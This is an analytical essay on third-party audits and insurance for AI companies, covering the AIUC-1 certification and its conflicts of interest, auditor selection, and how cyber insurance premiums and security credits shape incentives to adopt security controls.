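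Gujarat had hundreds of factories and more than thirty audit firms, but there are only a few leading AI companies and few outsiders who can test them well. Random assignment might send a company an auditor who spent last year inside a rival, and every re-check would let another team see the company's secrets. Auditors also take a long time to learn how a large AI facility works. For settings of that kind, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year.

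The Gujarat factories cut pollution because a regulator acted on the reports. An honest finding about an AI company will change little unless an insurer, customer or regulator acts on it. The company will then probably fix whatever that party punishes.

### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has made the main attempt so far to join an audit to an insurance policy in AI. In July 2025 it announced its standard, AIUC-1, and $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). By September 2026 it had raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

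AIUC-1 covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing from a firm that helps applicants, counts 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. These counts may have changed, because AIUC collects suggestions every quarter from researchers, large buyers of AI and the companies it certifies.

AIUC's staff first compare the applicant with the standard. They then help it close the gaps, and they run the technical tests, as the Cloud Security Alliance describes. The tests include red teaming with thousands of attack scenarios. An outside audit firm reviews the company's policies and other evidence. Schellman was the first firm AIUC accredited for this work, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers a similar audit of operational controls. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats its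 own tests at least every quarter.

Two of AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, explained the business in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host, Nathan Labenz, is an investor in AIUC. The developer of the agent pays a yearly fee, which Kvist confirmed was broadly in the five- to six-figure range. He said that up to 25% of certain attacks succeed in the first round of testing, and that fixes often cut that rate by 90%.

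Labenz objected that real attackers adapt to new defences. He cited a study in which human testers eventually got past every defence they faced, so a low failure rate against known attacks may not last. Kvist agreed that testing has no clear stopping point, and said that in practice the amount depends on how much assurance the market wants and will pay for. The developer pays for AIUC-1, so a developer whose customers ask few questions has little reason to buy more testing.

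ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, received the first policy backed by the standard in February 2026. Certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, and that traditional insurers back it.

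Reinsurance News quotes AIUC as saying that the cost and availability of its insurance depend directly on audit results. Kvist was more cautious in 2025, when he told Goldman that agents that pass the audit could get better terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. Neither account compares premiums for agents that passed and agents that did not, so neither shows that passing actually earns a discount.

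AIUC-1 certifies agent products, not whole AI facilities. According to Sensiba, one of the audit firms, the auditor and the applicant start by agreeing which product or agent to assess. Like a SOC 2 report limited to products, the certificate does not cover the systems that store the model weights. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that data centres would need their own standard, and that AIUC expected to write one and offer insurance based on it.

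### The objection to AIUC's business model

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, whereas ISO 42001 has accredited certification bodies and the AICPA governs SOC 2. The developer chooses its auditor. Because AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, the developer also decides what counts as one and which of its agents to certify. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step.

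Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt and the agencies gave inflated ratings. He also warns that audit firms offering "fast and easy" work have threatened the credibility of SOC reports, though he gives no example. He still regards an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone has tested controls specific to agents. He advises buyers to ask which agent, tools and data the report covered and to request the latest quarterly results.

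AIUC's help with closing gaps adds to the conflict of interest. Its staff first advise the applicant on fixes and later test whether they worked, so a failure would reflect badly on their own advice. Partly for this reason, American law restricts the other services that a financial auditor may sell to a company it audits. But a developer with three employees may not know how to fix what the testers find, and without help it might keep selling an unsafe agent.

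Kvist replied that insurance gives AIUC a stake in the result. He said the rating agency Moody's had nothing at stake except trust, so it did not bear the cost of the risks it helped create. If AIUC lowered its standards, certified agents would cause losses and AIUC would suffer.

How much AIUC would lose when agents it has certified fail depends on its contracts with insurers. Dattani said that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers would pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies, so after large losses it would receive much less, or nothing. But the insurers would pay the claims themselves, which Dattani said AIUC preferred to using its own balance sheet. The founders were describing a plan, and they did not say how large AIUC's share of the profit would be.

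Once the insurers' profit is gone, further losses make no difference to AIUC's share. In an example with invented figures, insurers collect $20 million in premiums on AIUC's policies, spend $14 million on claims and costs, and pay AIUC a quarter of the $6 million profit, or $1.5 million. AIUC gets nothing if claims and costs rise to $24 million, when the insurers lose $4 million, or to $200 million, when they lose $180 million.

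AIUC also earns certification fees, which do not depend on losses. If 150 customers each paid $60,000 a year, the fees would total $9 million. If easier tests attracted 30 more customers, AIUC would earn another $1.8 million a year, more than it could lose in a year from its share of the profit.

Kvist also argues that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses and it would go out of business. This is a serious threat to a young company that depends on a few insurers, and it may well deter AIUC more than the lost commission would. But it is also a threat to AIUC's reputation, and Kvist had said that reputation did not restrain Moody's. The threat should work best for frequent, modest losses, such as those caused by a chatbot that invents refund policies, because insurers would notice them within a year or two. But a lenient certifier could collect fees for a decade before a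 rare catastrophe exposed it.

AIUC has even less at stake when a customer buys the certificate but no insurance. Dattani expects this, since he thinks almost every valuable use of AI needs outside testing but only some uses need insurance. If an uninsured agent fails, the insurers lose nothing and AIUC's share of their profit stays the same.

### Remedies

Several proposed remedies would still let the client choose its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping around for an easy audit. Disclosure is relevant to their own work too, since Fortune (2026) lists AIUC among the funders of the non-profit institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote such audits. The institute has also received donations from current and former employees of leading AI companies. Readers who know about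 such ties can allow for them, but disclosure does not change what an auditor stands to gain from a lenient report.

They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction, because an auditor who hopes to work for the client next year has a reason to soften the findings. But few people know how leading AI companies work, and many of them have already moved between organisations in the field. For example, Kvist was Anthropic's first product hire, and Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, which has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. A long cooling-off period would exclude some of the best-qualified auditors, and the audit firm would still depend on the client's fee.

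Accreditation keeps out unskilled auditors, and the threat of losing it could discourage dishonesty. Gujarat accredited its auditors, limited repeat work and could revoke accreditation, but the auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings. They had little to fear because hardly anyone repeated their measurements. To do better, an accreditation scheme for AI auditors would probably need its own inspectors with access to the facilities.

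Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could do this. Their model is the non-profit body that oversees the auditors of American public companies under a 2002 law. It decides who may carry out audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. An equivalent for AI could repeat part of a few audits each year, such as the search for accounts that can read the model weights. It would need staff as skilled as the auditors they check, and the AI companies would have to trust one more organisation with their secrets.

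The American reforms did not change who pays. In 2002 three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but it did not become law. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would charge up front. Charging up front can weaken the link between an agency's fee and its conclusion, but a disappointed client can still use another agency next time.

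Pooled payment and random assignment address that problem because the client can neither choose nor dismiss its auditor. AI companies could pay into a fund whose managers would assign each company an auditor by lot. In Gujarat the two measures depended on each other. If a central fund had paid the auditors but factories had chosen them, auditors could still have won work by being known as lenient. If a factory had paid an auditor chosen by lot, it could have bargained the fee down until the money no longer covered proper measurements.

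A lottery for AI audits would have few firms to draw from. If eight firms were qualified, but three had recently worked for the client and three for its closest rivals, only two would be eligible. The AI companies would also have to stay out of the fund's management, or they could agree among themselves to admit only undemanding auditors. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost of the Gujarat reform at about $1,300 per factory and tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. An AI audit costs hundreds of times as much, so re-checks by a second team would cost much more too.

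An insurer could also hire the auditor, much as American insurers once funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposed laws under which developers would choose and pay the private organisations that certify them. The essay argues for compulsory insurance instead, because insurers would then have their own capital at stake in the assessment. A blog post by the Institute for Law and AI adds that once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from any further reduction in the risk. An insurer that pays the claims has far more to lose from a lenient audit than AIUC would under the plan its founders described.

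An insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay, so its auditor might spend three weeks on customer records and an afternoon on the model weights. An AI company that dislikes one insurer's auditor can also look for an insurer with a more lenient auditor.

The company's staff may also be less candid with an auditor who reports to the insurer. If an engineer admits that an emergency account bypasses the two-person rule, the insurer might use this admission to refuse a claim. An auditor hired by the company would be more likely to hear about the account but less likely to report it. The insurer could promise in the policy not to use audit findings against a claim unless the company had lied to the auditor, but the engineer's managers would still expect the insurer to consider the account when the policy came up for renewal.

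## How premiums are calculated, and whether better controls lower them

An honest audit of an AI company's access controls rewards the company only if an insurer responds by charging less or offering better terms. Insurers do account for security when they calculate premiums, but usually as a modest adjustment near the end. The size of the company, the amount of cover and competition among insurers often affect the price more.

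### Expected loss and the margin on top

The expected loss on a policy is the average amount the insurer would pay per year if the same year were repeated many times. To find it, the insurer multiplies each possible payment by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose an AI company wants $100 million of cover above a retention of $10 million (the figures are invented). Each year there is a 5% chance of a $30 million loss, for which the insurer would pay $20 million, and a 1% chance of a loss of $110 million or more, for which it would pay the full $100 million. The expected loss is 5% of $20 million plus 1% of $100 million, or $2 million.

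*The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2019) expresses the premium as the expected loss multiplied by a loading factor of at least 1. With a factor of 1, premiums would cover claims on average but leave nothing for staff, commissions or profit. With a factor of 1.5, the AI company would pay $3 million.

Part of this margin protects the insurer against errors in its own estimate, which can be large. Woods and colleagues used the prices that 26 insurers would charge a retailer with $50 million in revenue to estimate the losses each insurer seemed to expect. The same type of curve fitted best for 16 of the insurers, and their average expected loss was about $51,000 a year. Another insurer's prices implied $6.3 million. Most of that gap comes from extending the curve to losses far above the policy's limit, so the prices are weak evidence about rare, severe losses.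 Estimates for an AI facility are bound to be rougher, because so few such facilities exist.

In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues collected the explanations that insurers gave regulators for their cyber prices. One insurer had studied the rates of its main competitors, which the researchers translated as "We're using someone else's guess." Another estimated its trend in losses from ten years of data on fiduciary insurance, which covers the people who manage pension and benefit plans.

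The margin also has to cover accumulation risk, the risk that many customers claim at once. Say an insurer has 100 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim, and so expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will get more than five in the same year less than once a millennium, so $50 million in reserve is nearly always enough. But if all 100 customers depend on one AI model and claim together when it fails, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. It must keep that money available or buy reinsurance, and whoever puts up the money wants a return. At 5% a year, the return on $1 billion is $50 million, five times the expected claims.

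A developer can reduce this risk by making its model less likely to fail, but its own premium may not fall as a result, because its customers pay the margin in their premiums.

### The formula and a worked quote

American insurers that sell in the state-licensed market have to file their price tables with regulators, and anyone can read many of them. The usual calculation is a chain of multiplications:

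premium = base rate × sector factor × limit factor × retention factor × claims-history factor × security factor

The base rate depends on the company's revenue or assets. Each factor equals 1 for a standard case, less than 1 for a cheaper one and more than 1 for a dearer one. Woods and colleagues reproduce part of a real filing, in which the insurer groups industries into hazard classes:

| Revenue | Base rate | Retention | Factor | Limit | Factor | Hazard class | Factor |
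|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million or less | $1,914 | $10,000 | 1 | $500,000 | 0.809 | 1 | 0.804 |
| $10–20 million | $2,603 | $25,000 | 0.95 | $1 million | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $20–50 million | $3,502 | $50,000 | 0.89 | $2 million | 1.132 | 3 | 1.497 |
| $50–100 million | $5,225 | $100,000 | 0.82 | $3 million | 1.245 | 4 | 1.905 |

A retailer in the highest of these revenue bands, in hazard class 2, with a $1 million limit and a $25,000 retention, would pay $5,225 × 0.95, or $4,964. If it chose a retention of $100,000 instead of $10,000, it would save 18% without improving its security. A company that grows from the third revenue band to the fourth pays a 49% higher base rate, which would outweigh any security credit it was likely to earn that year.

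A leading AI developer is far too large for this table, so the quote here is hypothetical. It uses the $3 million calculated above as the base premium, already adjusted for limit and retention, and assumes a clean claims record. With a sector factor of 1.3, the premium before any security adjustment is $3.9 million. If the underwriter can give a security credit of at most 20%, the company can save up to $0.78 million, which would reduce the premium to $3.12 million.

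The cap on credits can keep the premium from falling as much as the risk does. Suppose a new control halved the chance of the largest loss, from 1% to 0.5%. The insurer's expected loss would fall by a quarter, so a fully risk-based premium would fall by $0.975 million, more than the largest credit allows. But if the policy does not pay for the value of stolen model weights, a control that only prevents their theft would barely change the expected loss, so the fair credit for it would be close to zero even if it protected many outsiders.

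The claims-history factor rewards security less directly. *A Bonus-Malus Framework for Cyber Risk Insurance and Optimal Cybersecurity Provisioning* (Xiang, Neufeld and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme like the no-claims bonus in car insurance, in which the premium falls after a year without a claim and rises after a year with one. In the paper's simulations, a well-designed scheme overcame moral hazard.

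A no-claims bonus would work less well for rare disasters. If one AI company has a 2% chance of a serious theft each year and another has a 1% chance, their chances of going ten years without one are 82% and 90%. The insurer would most likely see two clean records and charge both companies the same. Xiang and colleagues also note that policyholders in such schemes cover small losses themselves to keep their bonus. The insurer then never hears about some of the minor incidents that might have warned it of a weak control.

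### What the filings show about security

Romanosky and colleagues studied more than 180 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California and from large insurers, made between 2007 and 2017 and including 96 sets of price tables. They found three ways of setting prices, only one of which took the applicant's security into account.

The simplest pricing method was a flat rate, used mainly for small businesses. One insurer assumed a 0.2% yearly chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60. It charged $153, of which 35% was its margin. Every customer paid the same, so a business that improved its security saved nothing on its premium. Some other insurers started from a base rate for the company's size and adjusted it for sector and the amount of cover. The rest also adjusted it for the company's answers to questions about security and privacy.

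*Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts security investments* (Woods and Simpson, 2018) reports that only 33% of the insurers in Romanosky and colleagues' research considered security when setting prices. Many of the others still asked about it, partly because the answers could decide whether they offered cover. Some underwriters also told Woods they expected the link between security and losses to become clear as the market matured.

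Where security did affect the price, a well-maintained policy document could be enough to earn the full credit. One Californian insurer in Romanosky and colleagues' sample asked whether the applicant had an information security policy, and whether it kept the policy current and reviewed it at least once a year. The insurer multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers were yes, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if both were no. On a $10,000 premium, the best and worst results differ by $4,000.

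The same insurer's other pricing factors included one for contracts with outside technology providers. For this factor, the insurer asked, among other things, whether the applicant reviewed the provider's latest SAS 70 report, a forerunner of SOC 2, or a similar risk assessment. This is a small example of an audit affecting a price, although the audit was of a supplier and the applicant only had to read the report.

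Woods and colleagues began with 131 Californian filings, excluded 40 with flat rates and others that did not suit their method, and studied 26 sets of price tables filed between 2008 and 2018. Underwriters could choose many of the multipliers that adjusted premiums for a customer's characteristics, often within a range of 0.75 to 1.25. The researchers could not compare the credit for a given control across insurers, because one insurer might list "privacy controls" and another encryption.

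In his thesis, Woods describes one of the more objective price tables. A company with a chief information officer paid 25% less, and one without a risk management department paid 25% more. The table also had ten questions about security, and each answer changed the price by around 5%, or $195,000 on the invented $3.9 million quote. In his interviews in Britain, one underwriter said good logging would earn nowhere near a 10% discount, and another said the discount for accreditation to a security standard would be "not necessarily massive".

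The filings are good evidence of how insurers calculated prices, since a regulator can revoke the licence of an insurer that ignores its own tables. But when a table lets the underwriter choose any factor from 0.75 to 1.25, the underwriter can follow it exactly and still set the price largely by instinct. Two equally secure companies could get different credits, and neither could tell from the published table what to improve.

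Pricing may have become more fine-grained since then, but the newer evidence is more limited. Xiang and colleagues reviewed product material from AIG, Allianz and Chubb in December 2020 and concluded that the products did not yet explicitly take account of a customer's spending on prevention. Brochures are weak evidence of this, because an insurer can give credits without advertising them. The insurer Coalition did advertise them. In *Cyber insurance pricing shouldn't be a secret*, Aten and Carr (2022) explain that accurate pricing requires reviewing a business's controls and technology as well as its industry, revenue and past experience. They were promoting their own company, and reviewing controls does not show how much those controls affect the price.

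Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, a practice they want AI insurers to copy. This is the only recent figure. The largest discounts in filings from a decade earlier were about the same size, so any progress since then has probably been in how many insurers give discounts and how carefully they check security. Trout and colleagues' examples of what earns the discount are multi-factor authentication, sound backups, and software that monitors each computer for signs of an intrusion. All three help against ransomware, but none of them stops authorised employees or AI agents from misusing their existing access.

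### Terms other than price

An underwriter who is unhappy with an applicant's security can change the terms instead of the price, or refuse cover altogether. If an AI company is seeking $300 million of cover from twelve insurers at $25 million each, one refusal does little harm as long as the broker can find a replacement. If five refuse and nobody replaces them, the company gets only $175 million. Refusal is most effective when cover is scarce and when lenders or customers insist that the company be insured.

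An insurer can also make a control a condition of cover. A company can turn down a discount and pay the full price, but it can't pay more to avoid a condition. The condition only works if someone checks that the company has met it.

A higher retention makes the company bear more of each loss. In the earlier example, raising it from $10 million to $30 million would leave the company to pay the whole $30 million loss, so the company would have more reason to prevent that loss and the insurer would have none. A lower limit has the same effect on the largest losses, until the company runs out of money. The insurer can also set a lower limit for one kind of loss, for instance by paying up to $100 million in general but only $10 million when an AI agent caused the damage.

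Exclusions vary in how well they encourage security. If a policy excludes losses caused by an AI agent that had permanent access to the whole network, the company can regain the cover by restricting the agent's access, so the exclusion works much like a required control. But if a policy excludes all AI losses, no security improvement would restore the cover.

### Companies too large for the tables

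Most of the price tables that Woods and colleagues examined stop at a certain revenue, above which the insurer sets a price on request. But one table in Romanosky and colleagues' sample covers companies with up to $100 billion in assets, at a base rate of $45,000, nine times the rate for a company with less than $100 million. The sector factors in their example range only from 0.85 for accountants and builders to 1.20 for hospitals and data aggregators. Tables like these could give an AI developer a similar price to a supermarket chain of the same size.

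When underwriters negotiate a premium, they can account for factors that the rating tables leave out. A premium of several million dollars can pay for a proper assessment, and the underwriter can tie a credit to a specific control and a specific audit. Trout and colleagues report that insurers of nuclear power stations, which are also few and large, have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

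Trout and colleagues also think revenue is a crude measure of exposure to AI losses and would prefer to measure how much AI a customer uses. One AI developer might run a few agents in a sealed test environment, while another with equal revenue lets thousands write and run code on its main network. An insurer that negotiates each policy individually can ask for usage figures and charge the second company more.

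Underwriters have few past losses at AI developers to learn from, and may give only a small discount for a control whose effect nobody has measured. A developer that wants more cover than the market readily offers also has less bargaining power. If only eight insurers are willing to take part and the developer needs all eight, the price must be high enough to persuade the most reluctant one.

Large companies often buy cover in layers, with each insurer paying only after the layer below is used up. Woods and colleagues found that insurers tend to price the upper layers as a percentage of the first layer's price. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company buys three layers of $25 million each. The first costs $1 million, the second costs 70% of that, and the third costs 50% of the first, for a total of $2.2 million. If the first insurer gives a 20% security credit, the prices of the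 upper layers fall by 20% too, and the company saves $440,000.

Pricing by percentage makes the reward larger, but it may reward the wrong controls. The first insurer pays for frequent, moderate losses, so it may give a discount for good backups. The third insurer pays only when losses exceed $50 million. If it copies the first insurer's discount, it charges less because of a control that may do nothing to prevent the losses it covers.

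### The market cycle

Cyber premiums also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to any customer's security. Prices rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 as ransomware claims increased, and have fallen globally since the third quarter of 2023 as insurers competed for business (Dyson, S&P Global, 2026).

The standard measure of cyber insurance prices is an index from the broker Marsh, which compares prices with those of a year earlier. By this measure, prices fell 6% in the third quarter of 2025 (Insurance Journal, *Rates in Review*, 2025), 7% in the fourth (*Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025*, 2026) and 4% in the third quarter of 2026, the thirteenth quarterly decline in a row (Hemenway, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, 2026). A company that renewed in the third quarter of both years at the average global change would have paid nearly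 10% less after the two renewals, even if its security had got worse.

Dyson quotes Serena France-Hayhurst, Marsh's head of UK cyber placement, as saying that British premiums fell by 7% on average, but by 19% for companies with revenue of £1 billion to £5 billion. A 19% reduction in the $3.9 million quote would be $0.74 million, almost as much as the largest possible security credit. A finance director who saw the premium fall by that much could easily conclude that the new security programme had paid for itself.

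Good security still lowers a company's premium when market prices fall. The saving is the difference between what the company pays with a control and what it would pay without it in the same market. A 20% credit stays at 20% but is worth less in dollars. After a 19% fall, the $3.9 million quote becomes $3.16 million, and the largest credit shrinks from $780,000 to $632,000. The company also never sees the price it would have paid without the control. An insurer could make the saving visible by quoting prices with and without the control.

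Competition does more harm when it leads insurers to stop distinguishing between customers. An insurer trying to win customers may offer them all the price it would give the best-defended company, or skip awkward questions about security. Competition also loosens other terms. Hemenway reports that in the third quarter of 2026 buyers of commercial insurance could generally get broader cover, higher limits and lower deductibles (retentions) along with lower prices. An underwriter who demanded a new security control at that point risked losing the customer to a less demanding competitor.

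By late 2026 the fall in prices seemed to be ending, at least in the United States. In September, *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported that American prices were still declining, but that buyers had to work harder for reductions and insurers were paying out a growing share of their premiums in claims. Marsh's figures showed American cyber prices flat in the third quarter. France-Hayhurst said prices were still above their pre-2019 level, and the insurers Dyson interviewed considered them adequate.

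These averages may not describe an AI developer well, because Marsh's index covers every industry. Insurance Journal notes that the index leans towards larger accounts, so it is a better guide to a developer's premium than to a small firm's. Hemenway reports that underwriters were looking more closely at AI-related cyber risks even as general prices fell. Commercial property prices fell by 10% in the same quarter, but the shortage of cover for the largest data centres may have kept their owners from benefiting much.

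If claims keep rising, insurers may raise prices selectively. David Warr, who manages cyber insurance at QBE in Britain, told Dyson that increases would probably target the industries under attack. For AI companies, this would mean a higher sector factor. If break-ins at two careless developers raised it from 1.3 to 1.7, the premium for a third developer with excellent controls and the full 20% credit would rise from $3.12 million to $4.08 million.

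## Whether a lower premium is enough to change a company's decision

Security controls cost an AI company money every year, in staff, equipment and delay. In return, the company can expect to bear smaller losses itself, and it may pay a lower premium. If its managers care only about average financial results, they will buy a control when its yearly cost is less than the sum of these two savings.

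### A control that costs $40 million a year

Suppose a control costs $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% (all figures here are invented). The disaster would cost the company $2 billion, of which its insurer would pay $500 million. It would also cost outsiders $50 billion that the company would not have to pay, perhaps because no court would hold it responsible for what thieves did with its model.

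| Whose losses count | Fall in expected uninsured loss | Fall in premium | Yearly benefit of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's, with no insurance | $20 million | None | $20 million |
| The company's, with a flat premium | $15 million | None | $15 million |
| The company's, with an exact risk-based premium | $15 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| Everyone's | Not applicable | Not applicable | $520 million |

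A flat premium weakens the company's incentive by $5 million, because that much of the saving goes to the insurer. This moral hazard could change the decision about a cheaper control. If the control cost $18 million, the company would buy it when uninsured or with an exact premium, but not with a flat one. If the insurer charged $10 million and capped the discount at 20%, the benefit would be $17 million, so the company would again turn the control down.

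At $40 million, the company turns the control down in every case, although each dollar spent on it would prevent $13 of expected losses. Exact pricing removes moral hazard, but outsiders' losses don't affect the premium because the insurer doesn't pay for them either. A bigger discount would not change the decision. The exact premium without the control is $10 million a year, so even if the insurer gave free cover to any company with the control, the benefit to the company would be only $25 million.

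Real premiums are often a smaller share of the cover. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, and occasionally ten times as much for large, complicated risks. At 0.5%, $500 million of cover costs $2.5 million, and a 25% discount saves $625,000. At ten times that rate, the discount saves $6.25 million, which is less than Anthropic's revenue for one hour.

Liability could make the control worth buying for the company, which the discount cannot do. If the company had to pay more than 4% of the outsiders' losses, its own loss would rise by more than $2 billion and the control would be worth more than $40 million to it. It would then buy the control with or without insurance, as long as any insurer covering the extra liability priced that liability accurately.

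### What screening can restore

Exact pricing requires the insurer to know whether the company has the control. Suppose an audit passes every company that has the control, but also 40% of those that lack it. A company without the control then has a 40% chance of getting the $5 million discount anyway, so installing the control raises its expected discount by only $3 million.

*Designing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu, 2018) presents a mathematical model of a company choosing how much effort to put into security. More effort makes the company's losses smaller on average and less variable. Before selling a policy, the insurer screens the company, for example with a questionnaire or an outside audit. The result equals the company's true effort plus a random error, and a better result lowers the premium. The paper proves that, in the model, a company puts in more effort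 when the screening is more accurate. But even when the screening is perfect, a single insured company never puts in more effort than it would have without insurance.

This is because the company in this result is risk-averse, so it would pay extra to avoid uncertainty. In the $40 million example, managers without insurance might value the control at $30 million, with $20 million for the lower average loss and $10 million for worrying less. Full insurance would remove the worry without the control, so they would value the control at only $20 million, even with an exact premium. If the company cares only about average losses, the model has no insurance market, because the company gains nothing from transferring its risk and the insurer cannot make a profit. Large companies are closer to caring only about averages, but they have other reasons to buy insurance, such as the services included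 or a customer's demand.

Instead of screening companies, an insurer could raise the premium after a loss, as Xiang and colleagues proposed, but this gives companies little incentive to improve security when losses are rare. If a disaster would raise the next premium by $100 million, a control that cuts the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point saves the company an average of $1 million a year. Khalili, Zhang and Liu (2019) proved in *Effective Premium Discrimination for Designing Cyber Insurance Policies with Rare Losses* that, as the chance of a loss approaches zero in their model, a surcharge after a loss no longer produces any effort to prevent one. Screening beforehand can still work if it is accurate enough and the insurer's expected loss is large enough compared with the cost of prevention.

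Their model also allows for a company that relaxes its security once the insurer has assessed it. For example, an AI company might restrict its agents' access before an audit in March and loosen the restrictions in April, when engineers complain. The researchers suggest a second assessment during the policy period, with an extra charge if the result is worse. This would give the company a reason to keep the restrictions, but the insurer would have to pay for the second assessment, and the company would have to let the auditor back in.

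### Companies that cannot pay for the harm

So far, exact pricing has only given back the incentive that insurance took away. Trout's framework, published in December 2025, is an attempt to explain when insurance can do better than that. Its first step is to look for distortions, meaning reasons why a company was already taking too little care before it bought insurance. An insurer that can correct one of them has the potential to reduce harm. The second step is to ask whether the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market are of a kind that makes insurers do the work. (Trout says that he finished the research before he joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and that the company did not fund it.)

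The best-known distortion is that a company may be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay the damages it would owe. Suppose a firm with $300 million in assets faces the same 2% chance of a disaster, and would owe $2 billion in damages. Without insurance it can lose only its assets, so the control is worth 1% of $300 million, or $3 million a year. If the firm had to carry $2 billion of cover priced at exactly the expected loss, its premium would be $40 million a year without the control and $20 million with it. The control would then be worth $20 million a year, nearly seven times as much as it is to the uninsured firm.

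The firm would buy this cover only if required to, because it would pay $40 million a year to avoid an average loss of $6 million. The premium might also put the firm out of business. That could be the right result if the firm's activity does more harm than good, but it would be a mistake if the insurer had overestimated the risk.

Such a firm may be more careful than the $3 million suggests, because bankruptcy would also cost its owners their future profits. If they expected those profits to be worth $3 billion, they could lose $3.3 billion, and the control would be worth $33 million to them. Trout takes this point from two economists, Evans and Gilpatric. But they also found that a firm takes even less care if it is more likely to fail by running out of money than through an accident, because spending on safety makes running out of money more likely. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in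 this position, because they worry more about falling behind their competitors than about a rare disaster.

Trout concluded that the largest AI developers could pay for losses that insurers could cover. He estimated that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of insurance, and Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He was much less sure about the start-ups OpenAI and Anthropic. Using figures from mid-2025, he thought a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt Anthropic, which then had revenue of about $2 billion a year, although it might be able to raise more money.

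Newer figures support his conclusion in Anthropic's case, since a $20 billion judgment would take only about 15% of the $131 billion in its October 2026 prospectus. Investors might still abandon the company after a disaster, but a judgment of that size would no longer clearly bankrupt it. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, which had annual revenues of roughly $30 million and $100 million when Trout wrote, were probably still judgment-proof at that level.

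Insurance can correct the problem only for losses that are larger than a company's assets and smaller than what insurers can cover. For the firm with $300 million, those are losses between $300 million and about $20 billion. Anthropic can pay more than insurers can, so insurance can't correct the problem there, even though a large enough judgment would still ruin the company.

Trout also asks whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He expects that they would not, and concludes that other distortions matter more. This is only a hunch, but if it is right, it also counts against relying on premiums, because managers who would barely change their behaviour over a $20 billion reserve are unlikely to rearrange their network for a discount of a few million dollars.

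### Optimism, advice and customers' demands

An insurer might improve a company's decisions if it rates the risk higher than the founders do. Suppose the founders in the $40 million example believe the yearly chance of a disaster is only 0.2% and the control would cut it to 0.1%. Without insurance, they would value the control at $2 million. If an insurer that believes the original figures sells them $500 million of cover at an exact premium, the control saves them $5 million on the premium and, by their own estimate, $1.5 million in expected uninsured losses. The control is now worth $6.5 million to them, more than three times as much as before, even though their view of the risk hasn't changed.

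However, the same founders would value the cover at about $1 million a year, while the insurer would charge $10 million. Khalili, Zhang and Liu found that screening can work when the client thinks losses are less likely than the insurer does, but their client buys the policy because it fears a huge loss, and confident founders may not have that fear. Trout accepts that optimistic people tend to buy too little insurance, so overconfident companies are the least likely to pay for an outside opinion, even though they need it most.

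The insurer also has to judge the risk better than the founders do. *On the Role of Risk Perceptions in Cyber Insurance Contracts* (2022) identifies two conditions that together ensure an insured client invests at least as much in protection as it would uninsured. It interprets one of them to mean that the insurer estimates the harm more expertly than the client. Insurers have almost no record of disasters at AI developers to learn from. Trout replies that they have long experience of other rare disasters, and that regulators make them plan for such events. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. This gives insurers a reason to think hard about the catastrophes they cover, but it is an equally good reason to refuse that coverage.

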